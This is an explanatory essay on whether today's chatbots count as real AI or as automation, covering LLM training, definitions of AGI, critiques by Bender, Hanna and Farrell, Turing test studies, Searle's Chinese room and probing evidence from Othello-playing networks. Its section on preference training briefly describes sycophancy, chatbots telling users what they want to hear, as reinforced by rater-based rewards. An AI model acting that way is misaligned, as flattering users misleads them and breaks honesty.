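# Are today's chatbots real AI or automation, and what would count as a transformative AI event?

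## What "AI", "automation" and "chatbot" refer to

A chatbot is a computer program that people use by conversing with it in writing or speech. The best-known ones today, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that developers train first to predict the next piece of text and then to be useful. More than a billion people use such programs every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Some researchers, and companies such as OpenAI, regard these systems as a step toward general intelligence, while others regard them as a new way to automate tasks that people already knew how to do. People also disagree about what would show that AI had transformed society, and in both disputes they often use the same words for different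 things.

The word "chatbot" refers to a program that holds conversations, however it works. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that looked for key words in what a user typed and followed fixed rules to turn the sentence back into a question, as a psychotherapist might. According to the Computer History Museum, Weizenbaum was alarmed that users put emotion and meaning into these exchanges even when they knew the program understood nothing. A convincing conversation is therefore weak evidence of how the program behind it works. Today's chatbots are convincing for other reasons, and much of the dispute over whether they are real AI is about how to interpret those reasons.

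### How developers make a chatbot

An LLM is a very large set of numbers arranged in layers, with a weight on each connection that sets how strongly one number affects another. The computer converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them layer by layer, and produces an output. The weights start out random, and training changes them repeatedly until the outputs come close to a target. Programmers write the training procedure, but they don't write rules for grammar or French history.

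In pre-training, the first stage of training, the network learns to predict the next token, which may be a word or a fragment of one. It receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the passage is "the coffee was too hot to" and the next token is "drink", a network that gave "drink" a probability of 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.69, and one that gave it 0.01 incurs 4.6. An algorithm then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and the process repeats with more text.

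The Computer History Museum likens this to the predictive text on a phone, but on a far bigger scale, with more than a trillion words that would take one person about 50,000 years to read non-stop. Newer models train on more than web pages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists over a million hours each of audio and video, partly as transcripts and captions. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic combined public web text with private datasets and synthetic data generated by other models. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

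The phone comparison describes the procedure correctly but can mislead about the result. Much of the text on the web is hard to predict without some knowledge of its subject. The network can give a high probability to the last line of a worked sum only if its weights store that sum or carry out something like the arithmetic. A limited number of weights can't store everything in a trillion words, so training favours patterns that help predict many passages. People disagree about how far those patterns amount to understanding.

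Pre-training produces a base model, which does little except continue text. If a user gives it a question, it may well continue with more questions, as in an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions paired with good responses, which number from thousands to millions according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026). The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, and developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response a person would prefer. The LLM then writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the LLM's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A simpler method, direct preference optimisation, trains the LLM on the human choices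 without a reward model.

This stage gives a chatbot its helpful manner and teaches it to refuse some requests, but it also passes on the raters' weaknesses. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio (2026) objects to the UN panel's statement that chatbots "developed" sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. He argues that training on human preferences strengthened the habit and that executives chose to release the product anyway. He has a good case on the mechanism, since a reward model trained on ratings that favor agreement will reward agreement.

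Human preferences are a poor guide to whether a proof is right, however, so for mathematics and programming developers now rely on a different reward, in which a computer checks whether the answer matches or the code passes its tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model with a reward that depended only on correct format and a correct answer, and the model developed long written-out reasoning without any human preference data. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this kind of training is now the dominant way to build reasoning models and agents. It matters to the dispute about general intelligence because a model trained this way can in principle become better than the people whose writing it started from, since no person has to recognise good work for the score to go up. But the method needs tasks that a machine can mark, and much human work can't be marked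 that way.

### From a prompt to an answer

Bengio and colleagues print two lightly adapted real responses to a riddle about something that is dark as night in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned.

The chatbot's software cuts the riddle into tokens, puts the developer's standing instructions in front of it and runs the whole text through the network, which calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until the network produces a token that marks the end. In the model without reasoning, the loop led straight to the wrong answer, "sugar cube". A sugar cube is white, but each new token continues the text so far, so the rest of the response had to justify the answer by explaining that the cube looks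 dark once it is in coffee.

The reasoning model went through the same loop but wrote out its working first. It took the riddle line by line, tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, noted that "morning light" suits coffee, and then answered "a coffee bean". The working is untidy (at one point it describes a candle being ground down as it burns), but it helped because every later token could draw on the candidates already written. Developers call this working a chain of thought. It uses more computing when the model is run, and it sometimes repeats itself without making progress, as Bengio and colleagues note.

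### From a chatbot to an agent

An LLM on its own only outputs text. It acts on the world through the software around it, which engineers call a harness or scaffolding. Suppose a user asks it to find the cheapest train to Lyon on Friday and add it to their calendar. The model makes a tool call, which is a line of text in an agreed format that names a function, "search trains", and fills in the date and destination. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues with another search or a call to the calendar. Memory works in much the same way, with the model writing notes to a file and the harness feeding them back later. Tools can also supply information newer than the training data. Claude Fable 5.1's knowledge stops at June 2026, so anything newer must come from a search or the user.

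An LLM that runs in such a loop, over many steps and toward a goal, is an agent, though there is no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, which requires that the LLM direct its own process and use of tools. A simple script that buys the same train ticket every Friday arguably meets OpenAI's definition but clearly fails Anthropic's. At the upper end, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can run ambiguous engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand.

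### Four terms

Most official definitions of AI are broad. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. The EU's AI Act largely follows this wording. Chatbots easily meet this definition, so in this sense they are real AI. So are programs that rank films for a streaming service and some older systems that reason from stored knowledge.

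Salvaggio traces how the wording of official AI definitions has changed. The OECD's 2019 definition included the phrase "human-defined objectives", which its 2023 revision dropped. The EU's 2024 law kept the statement that people design these systems to operate with some autonomy. The UN panel left that out too, and described systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio worries that policies borrowing such language leave out the people who set the goals. He is right that the wording has shifted away from people, but this changes little about which systems the definitions cover.

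Automation means having a machine do a task that a person used to do, however the machine works. The word describes a use, while "AI" describes a kind of system, so something can be both. A dishwasher automates a chore but contains no significant AI. A chatbot that answers the questions a call centre used to answer is both AI and automation. AlphaFold, an AI system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, is mostly not automation, because nobody had been doing most of that work. Laboratories had worked out only a small fraction of that number by experiment. "Is it AI or automation?" is therefore a badly formed question, and people who ask it usually want to know whether the system has a general ability or a large collection of particular ones.

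Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to AI with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. There is no agreed test for it. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition measures generality by how much work machines could take over, so automation on a large enough scale would count as AGI.

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, though writers differ on how to measure such a change. The everyday use of "transformative" is looser and can mislead. The UN panel compares AI with the steam engine and electricity because of the breadth of its applications, but a technology can be used in every office without remaking the economy. AI could also be transformative without being AGI, for example if a set of narrow systems made energy or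 medicine radically cheaper. Conversely, a very general system might change little for years if law or cost kept people from using it.

### The two sides

Some people would rather talk about automation than AI. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call "AI" a marketing term that covers unrelated technologies, and point out that nobody sells calculators as AI even though they beat everyone at arithmetic. They propose asking what a given product automates, such as a loan decision, the sorting of images, a recommendation, a translation, or the production of plausible text. They consider some of these tools sensible, including modern spell-checkers and software that helps radiologists read scans. They object that people cannot help imagining a mind behind a chatbot's fluent language, as ELIZA's users did, and then trust the chatbot with work that needs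 judgement. People who hold this view can grant that LLMs keep improving, but only at tasks for which companies have collected data and built rewards. A high mark in a bar exam shows little about legal practice, because a lawyer's work does not consist of answering exam questions.

People on the other side point out that developers did not prepare the models for most of these tasks one by one. The same weights that solve the coffee riddle also translate and write software, and they came out of a single training process. The UN panel, which takes no side on AGI, observes that language models learn ways of transforming sentences as well as stored templates, and that this allows novel output. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 paper from Microsoft Research, went further and argued that such models show real intelligence. Later results have strengthened the case. *GPT-6 Astra*,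 OpenAI's launch announcement for its September 2026 model, credits the model with helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, whose solutions could not have been in the training text. People on this side hold that an LLM's abilities are already broad, extend beyond its training examples, and will widen with more training and better tools. They need not believe that it works like a brain or feels anything.

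Mathematics is a difficult case for the view that today's systems are automation, because open problems are by definition tasks that people did not know how to do. But it is less decisive evidence for real AI than it seems, because proofs are the kind of product a computer can check. The main question is how these systems perform on tasks that nobody has prepared and whose results no machine can check.

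This affects forecasts, regulation and how to assess company claims. The UN panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. If the ability behind that trend is general, a forecaster has reason to expect something similar in law or management. If it comes from rewards that a computer can check, the trend may be largely limited to software and mathematics. Lawmakers face a similar choice between rules for the model itself, such as tests before release, and rules for each use, such as lending or hiring, with the deploying company responsible for the outcome. "Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI's president Greg Brockman told reporters at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, according to Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet*. The announcement supports this claim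 with near-perfect scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. But OpenAI defines AGI in terms of most of the economically valuable work that people do, so a buyer or regulator would need evidence about that work before accepting the claim.

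## Finding out which claim is being made

People who call a chatbot "real AI" may mean any of five things: that it does tasks which need intelligence in people, that it understands or has a mind, that it is general, that it learns new things efficiently, or that it changes the world. One of these can be true while the others are false. IBM's Deep Blue played chess, which takes intelligence in people, but it could do nothing else. Market prices have changed the world, but nobody thinks they understand anything. Before weighing the evidence, it helps to settle which claim the speaker is making and what would count against it.

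### Five claims

The claim about tasks is the oldest. In 1955 the mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues defined the problem of artificial intelligence as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. A chatbot that drafts good contracts meets this standard for that task. It fails if its drafts are poor in ordinary cases, or if people are secretly doing the work. In Jaffe's *What's Really Artificial About AI is AI Itself*, an interview with Bender and Hanna, Bender recalls a research job in the early 1990s in which she worked a restaurant database from a back room while participants believed they were talking to a computer. She also mentions Amazon's Go shops, where AI supposedly tracked purchases but people in India did the monitoring. A buyer can check for hidden human work by asking how often staff step in.

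Someone who says a chatbot understands may mean that it grasps what words refer to and what follows from them, or that it has experiences. A grasp of meaning should survive small changes, so if a model solves a puzzle but fails after someone renames the objects in it, that is evidence against the first claim. There is no agreed evidence for or against a chatbot having experiences. The computer scientist Morris (2026), in *VET*, points out that scientists cannot yet determine consciousness in machines and still debate how to define it in newborns and coma patients. According to two well-known arguments, the "stochastic parrots" paper and John Searle's Chinese room, fluent output alone could never settle whether a chatbot understands.

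Generality depends on how a system's abilities relate to one another. A person who can write a legal brief can almost certainly copy a table correctly, so employers infer the easy abilities from the hard ones. That inference is unsafe with today's models because, as Morris notes, their strengths and weaknesses follow a very different pattern from people's. Failing at easy tasks while succeeding at hard ones is evidence against generality, and so is needing new training data for each new field.

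The claim about learning concerns how much practice a system needs. A person can learn a new card game from a friend's ten-minute explanation and play it that evening. A system has a weaker claim to learning if it needs thousands of worked examples to do the same, or if it loses the skill when the conversation ends. Most chatbots do lose it, because their weights stay fixed while people use them, although the software around the model can save notes that carry some of it over. A model can have many skills and still learn slowly, because it may have acquired them from a trillion words of pre-training, which doesn't reduce the practice it needs to learn the next one.

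The last claim is about society, so no test of a model can confirm or refute it. If many people use AI but productivity, prices and employment follow their earlier trends, that counts against it. Critics offered this kind of evidence in 2025. Hanna pointed GeekWire to the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by roughly 0.05% a year for ten years. In Hendrix's podcast interview *Taking on the AI Con* (2025), she cited a Danish survey of about 25,000 workers that found little or no gain. These figures are fair evidence about the chatbots of the time, but weaker evidence about the agents that followed.

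### The case for saying "automation"

Bender and Hanna think "AI" is the wrong word to start the discussion from. In interviews about their book, they explain that they think the label makes people trust one product because another works well. A program that models protein folding, one that makes pictures and one that writes text are separate pieces of software, so success in one is not evidence that the others are reliable. Bender told Jaffe that nobody makes this mistake with older programs, since a spreadsheet's good arithmetic is no reason to trust a spellchecker.

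Fluent text makes the problem worse. People use language in nearly every job, so a program that writes text looks like a replacement for anyone whose work produces a document. Bender's example is the literature review in a scientific paper. A chatbot can write one, with citations, but the purpose of a review is for a scientist to read the earlier work, engage with it critically and build on it.

Calling a system "automation" leads to more practical questions about what goes into it and what comes out, who built it and with whose labour, how they evaluated it, and whom it benefits and harms. Bender says a system at the American insurer UnitedHealth effectively automated the denial of healthcare. If a regulator asks what such a system automates, the company has to explain which patients the system turns down, how often it is wrong and who saves money from its errors. Asking whether the system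 is intelligent would let the company talk about technology instead.

In their view, the harm falls largely on workers. Hanna expects AI to make most jobs worse rather than take them, because employers imagine the tools can replace a whole range of tasks, lay people off and then rehire them as gig workers. Other workers, in countries such as Kenya, India and Venezuela, label training data or take over when a system fails. Hanna predicts companies will get 70% to 80% of the way to full automation and still need people for the rest. She does praise Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation that built speech recognition and translation for its own language and kept control of the servers and the data.

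Their questions are good and apply to any system, however capable. The argument is weaker where it infers what a system can do from what it is called. Calling a system automation doesn't establish how many tasks it can take over, and the spreadsheet comparison suits separate programs better than a single LLM with many skills. Hanna's 70% to 80% is a forecast that may hold in some occupations and fail in others.

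Morris counts Bender and Hanna among those in what she calls AI denial. She sorts public statements about AI by valence (whether the speaker sees it as good or bad), effectiveness (how well it works) and trajectory (how fast it will improve, spread and take effect), and identifies four common stances.

| Stance | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Positive | Strong | Fast | Sam Altman's "The Gentle Singularity" |
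| Doom | Negative | Strong | Fast | Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| Denial | Negative | Weak | Slow | Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con* |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow | Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" |

Morris's main objection to denial is that the systems plainly work for many purposes. They take notes for doctors, who then have more time for patients, and they have found security flaws that human experts missed. She adds that critics compare AI with perfection when they should compare it with the person who does the job now, who also makes mistakes. Both points count against the view that LLMs are useless. She is less convincing when she sees a conflict between complaining that AI works badly and complaining that companies will adopt it too fast. Hanna argues that managers act on what they imagine the tools can do, and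 a bad tool in wide use does plenty of harm.

The four stances also group together people who disagree about what is true. Morris places the psychologist Gary Marcus in the denial stance too, but Marcus thinks that the current technique will fail and that systems that explicitly encode knowledge and logic would do better. Bender and Hanna, as Morris reads them, doubt that any computer can be intelligent. Better LLMs could change Marcus's mind but probably not theirs. Morris's scheme also doesn't cover how efficiently a system learns. It is useful for noticing a speaker's slant, but the five claims are more useful for working out what the speaker would have to prove.

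### LLMs as a social technology

Other critics compare LLMs with markets and government offices. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) starts from the price of a good, which summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know and want. Government statistics similarly summarise a population. Prices and statistics leave out most of the detail, but they let very large numbers of people coordinate without it. On this account, an LLM does the same for written culture by compressing an enormous body of text that people wrote and letting users rearrange it, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain language. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing, through the machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

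Farrell and colleagues contrast this with an intelligent agent, which perceives and acts on a changing world, revises its picture of that world from new evidence, and sets itself new goals. They argue that LLMs have no conception of truth and falsity, and that more data and computing power will not give them one. They accept that some future system could be an agent, since human brains are agents.

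In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) also ask what such a summary leaves out and who gains from the omission. They use an example from a history of nineteenth-century Chicago, where merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect each load. The owners of the grain elevators bought from farmers and then mixed in just enough good grain to lift a poor batch into a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how a technical-looking system was rigged. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar trouble where governments use LLMs in bureaucracies. They think people will be worse off because of something the system left out, and may struggle to say what it was.

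Someone who holds this view rejects the claim that chatbots understand, but can still accept the claim that they will change the world. Print, markets and bureaucracies helped to transform societies without having minds, and Farrell and colleagues write that comparing LLMs to them makes LLMs potentially more important, not less.

The account fits pre-training better than later stages of training. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) discusses it alongside "Move 37", a famous move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The move came out of games AlphaGo had played against itself, and the program estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Developers now also train LLMs with rewards that a computer checks, so "a summary of what people have written" describes less of what these models do than it did a few years ago.

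### Raising the bar

The AI effect is people's habit of no longer calling an ability intelligence once a machine has it. Pamela McCorduck wrote in her history *Machines Who Think* (1979) that every time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, "a chorus of critics" replied that it was not thinking. The computer scientist Larry Tesler said, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." McCorduck describes people who change their verdict after a machine succeeds, but if anyone adopts Tesler's sentence as a definition, the claim about tasks is false whatever a machine does.

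People are sometimes right to change their minds about whether a program is intelligent. When Weizenbaum published ELIZA in 1966, he wrote that once someone explains such a program in plain language, "its magic crumbles away" and the observer moves it from the shelf for intelligent things to the shelf for curios. ELIZA belonged on the second shelf, because a short list of rules could produce its conversations without any understanding.

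In May 1997 Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½, examining about 200 million positions a second. Many people then decided that chess had never been a sign of intelligence, only of fast calculation. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would be generally intelligent and do more than play chess. Deep Blue could only play chess, so it made sense to stop treating chess as evidence of general intelligence. But anyone who had said beforehand that championship chess takes intelligence, without claiming that it takes general intelligence, should have accepted that Deep Blue met their standard. It is easier to tell an honest revision from an excuse if people write down, before the result, which claim a test is meant to address.

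Alan Turing's test has the longest history of any test of this kind. In 1950 he proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In most modern versions, the interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person, and the machine's target is to be taken for the person 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

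Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, posted the best-known modern Turing test result in 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* later published it. Nearly 500 people took part. Interrogators typed to a person and a model side by side for five minutes, then chose which one they thought was human. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, they chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time, which was statistically level with the humans. Both models had been told to play a particular character. Without that instruction, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and LLaMa to 38%. ELIZA got 23%, and GPT-4o, also without a character, got 21%.

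Bergen concluded that the Turing test increasingly measures how humanlike a system seems rather than how intelligent it is. The results support him, although his conclusion looks like an example of the AI effect. ELIZA did slightly better than GPT-4o, which can do far more. A model that is judged human more often than real people are probably succeeded through charm and small mistakes.

Bergen also suspected that models could act human but could not work out for themselves how to do so. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, let ChatGPT 5.2 write its own instructions after reading the rules of the game. They ran the game in Finnish, for which there is much less training text, and preregistered a prediction that the model would fail. In the final judgements, 17 of 36 judges picked the person, 16 picked the model and 3 were undecided. Judges relied heavily on slang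 and colloquial spelling as signs of a human, and were wrong more often than right when they did. The researchers now treat the test as a measure of whether a system can pass as a member of a particular community.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, object that none of the studies claiming a pass had followed Turing's instructions. They ran 37 games with no time limit, and only one interrogator mistook GPT-4-Turbo for the person. Insisting on a rule that Turing wrote in 1950 does not add a new requirement, and their participants needed more than five minutes, which suggests that short games help the machine. But GPT-4-Turbo is older than the models that passed. Jones and Bergen also repeated their experiment with 15-minute games, and interrogators still identified the human correctly in only 41% of games against GPT-5.

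### Lowering the bar

Turing also predicted in his 1950 paper that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of a correct identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that this figure was never part of the test itself. The organisers of a 2014 event marking the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death treated it as the pass mark, and announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed after it fooled about a third of the judges. Its developers had given it the character of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, and Temtsin and colleagues suggest this may have made the judges more forgiving of its poor conversation. An earlier two-player study by Jones and Bergen gave GPT-4 a similar excuse by instructing it to be young, not very knowledgeable and bad at maths.

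A small sample can unintentionally make a test easier to pass. Segersven and Henttonen scored the judges as correct minus incorrect answers, divided by all answers, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model passed if this score did not differ significantly from 0, a rule that is easier to meet with fewer games. The judges scored (17 − 16) / 36, or 0.03. With 36 games and the reported spread, the 95% range runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, and judges at the top of that range would be right roughly two times in three. The best estimate is still that the judges were guessing.

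Companies can also announce success without first saying what would count as success. Hanna complains that OpenAI's definition of AGI never specifies which work counts as economically valuable. She also cites a leaked arrangement between Microsoft and OpenAI that tied the term to $100 billion in profit. A profit figure can at least be checked, but it measures a company's commercial success rather than what its AI can do. Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" in September 2026 without having told them what would show that it had not arrived.

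### Where the name came from, and whom it helps

Some of this vagueness goes back to the name. In the early 1950s McCarthy and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, were collecting papers for a book. Shannon wanted a modest title, so they called it *Automata Studies*. The contributions disappointed McCarthy because few of them dealt with making machines behave intelligently. So when he, Shannon, Marvin Minsky and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM asked the Rockefeller Foundation in 1955 to fund a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" to "nail the flag to the mast", as he later put it.

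The *Oxford English Dictionary* has no use of the term "artificial intelligence" earlier than the Dartmouth workshop proposal, according to Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"*. The proposal rested on a conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. According to the encyclopedia article *Dartmouth workshop*, McCarthy also wanted to avoid cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, because he would have had to accept its leading figure, Norbert Wiener, as a guru or argue with him.

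Not everyone at Dartmouth liked the name "artificial intelligence." *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI* quotes a history of the field that lists cybernetics, automata studies and complex information processing among the rival names. In Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell writes that Herbert Simon, the economist and computer scientist whose ideas he and Shalizi draw on, had mixed feelings about the term "AI" and regarded AI as one form of complex information processing. If the field had taken Simon's phrase as its name, few people today would be asking whether chatbots qualify.

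The name "artificial intelligence" helped raise money in 1955, and it still does. The historian Thomas Haigh calls AI a shifting brand, according to the podcast network TWiT. Neural networks dropped out of the brand for a time and returned decades later as "deep learning". Employers benefit too, because layoffs sound more like progress when attributed to AI. Bender argues that even predictions of doom help AI companies by making their products seem powerful.

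Calling AI "automation" ties it to issues that unions and regulators already know, such as pay, staffing and liability. The label can also suit a company, since a vendor that wants to stay outside the EU's AI Act has a reason to describe its product as ordinary software. Calling AI a "social technology" makes it a subject for social scientists, and Farrell, a political scientist, thinks they should be studying it. None of this is evidence for or against a label, but it is a good reason to translate the label into one of the five claims before arguing about it.

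### One sentence of hype, sorted

A typical product launch might include this sentence: "Our AI understands your customers, learns your business in an afternoon, handles any request as well as your best employee, and will transform your industry."

"Handles requests as well as your best employee" is the claim about tasks. The buyer can test it by running last month's requests through the system and having staff mark both sets of answers without knowing which came from the machine. If the seller says "any request", that is also a claim about generality, so the trial should include requests the seller has never seen. "Learns your business in an afternoon" is the claim about learning. The buyer can check it by explaining a new company policy to the system once and seeing whether it still applies the policy a week later. "Understands your customers" sounds like a claim about a mind, but the seller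 would almost certainly be satisfied with correct answers, in which case it adds nothing to the claim about tasks. "Will transform your industry" is the claim about changing the world, and no demonstration can support it. The buyer needs figures on costs, prices and employment from firms that have used the product for at least a year, compared with similar firms that have not.

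## Whether the system understands or only imitates

Philosophers and computer scientists argue about whether a chatbot grasps what its words are about or only reproduces patterns in text that people wrote. Correct answers alone don't settle this for them, and many look at how the system works. Some argue from the nature of computer programs or training data that a chatbot could not understand. Others examine what trained networks compute.

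### Three arguments that chatbots do not understand

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. Suppose a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The program could answer that he did not eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so, because Schank's team had given it general information about restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the program understood the story. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, called their view "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. He did not object to "weak AI", which treats programs as tools for studying minds.

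Searle, a philosopher who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing and an English rule book. Following the rules, he identifies incoming Chinese symbols only by shape and hands out others in response. He doesn't know that the incoming symbols are stories and questions, or that the ones he hands out are answers. He becomes so good at this that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so running the program doesn't make the computer understand Chinese either.

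Searle later set this out as a short proof, which SIUE's course notes, *Searle*, reproduce. Programs are formal, meaning they handle symbols by shape alone. Minds have contents, meaning thoughts are about things. Handling symbols by shape is not enough to produce contents, so running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

Critics dispute the claim that handling symbols by shape can never add up to understanding. Their best-known objection, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the room, and the whole, with its rule book and notes, does understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The system would then contain nothing outside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. But this assumes he would know about any understanding that went on inside him. A defender of the systems reply can say that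 the memorised rules run as a separate process whose contents he cannot report. Searle found this absurd, arguing that the part of him that handles Chinese knows only that one squiggle follows another, but that is the point in dispute.

Searle's argument allows that a program could answer perfectly, so it applies equally to ELIZA and to any future program, and no improvement in chatbots could count against it. For the same reason, it puts no limit on what chatbots can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes his 2010 restatement, whose conclusion concerns consciousness and intentionality, the property of being about something. Searle regarded the brain as a machine that thinks, and he expected an artificial machine with the same causal powers to think too.

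Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller made a riskier claim by predicting that a system trained only on text would eventually reveal its lack of understanding. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. It defines meaning as a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) that match an expression *e* with an intent *i* that a speaker can use *e* to convey. To understand an expression is to get from *e* to *i*. Someone who calls out "Open the window!" has an intent that concerns a real window, so a listener needs some link between the words and things outside language.

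Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages by underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and it learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then it cuts the cable and takes B's place. Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to fit the conversation. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus can't build one, because it has never connected "rope" or "coconut" with any object. It gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", which B often wrote. Later, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus has nothing useful to offer. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

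Bender and Koller make clear that this argument depends on the training data containing only form. They accept that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from computer code paired with tests of what it should do, provided the system can recognise those tests. Today's chatbots train on such extra signals, so the argument only partly applies to them, although a defender can still ask how much of a speaker's intent those signals carry.

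Bender and Koller also argue that the quantity of text is irrelevant, because speakers keep forming new intents and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This assumes that a system without meaning can only memorise. A network might instead extract general rules about how ropes and coconuts behave, since people who had handled them wrote the text.

A year later, Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others gave the view its slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They argue that speakers keep track of what their listeners know and intend, and that listeners make similar guesses to work out what speakers mean. Readers do this automatically with any text in a language they know, even text that no person wrote, so they find coherence in a model's output and credit the model with it. On this account, the model itself is "haphazardly stitching together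 sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they usually combine. "Stochastic" means that chance plays a part in which word comes next.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warns readers not to assume that fluent text has someone's meaning behind it, and that warning holds whatever goes on inside the model. In one of its examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's machine translation turned his Arabic "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. The fluent translation gave no hint of the error, and no person had meant what it said. The paper also makes a stronger claim, that a model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world", because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That reason doesn't support the claim. Training without a listener may well leave a network with no intent to communicate, but the network could still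 have built a model of the world if that helped it predict text, and researchers can check whether it did.

### Evidence from inside the models

The cleanest test uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-type network on 20 million randomly generated games. They gave it only lists of moves, each a token naming a square, without the rules or any indication that there was a board. After training, the next move it predicted as most likely was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training.

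The network could have done this by memorising games. To test that, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of training, which removed a quarter of all possible games. The retrained network still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time in games it could not have seen.

They then used probes to look for the board in the network's internal numbers. A probe is a small separate program trained to read a fact off those numbers, here whether a given square is black, white or empty. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, so most of the information came from the network's training, not from the probe.

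A probe can show that information is present without showing that the network uses it. So the researchers altered the network's internal numbers until the probe read one disc as a different colour. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, it averaged 0.12 wrong predictions per position for the new board, against 2.68 when the researchers left the numbers alone. The method worked even for arrangements of discs that no legal game could produce. Nanda and colleagues later found, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), that the network stores each disc as "mine" or "yours" for the player about to move, not as black or white. A much simpler probe could read the board when it looked for these labels.

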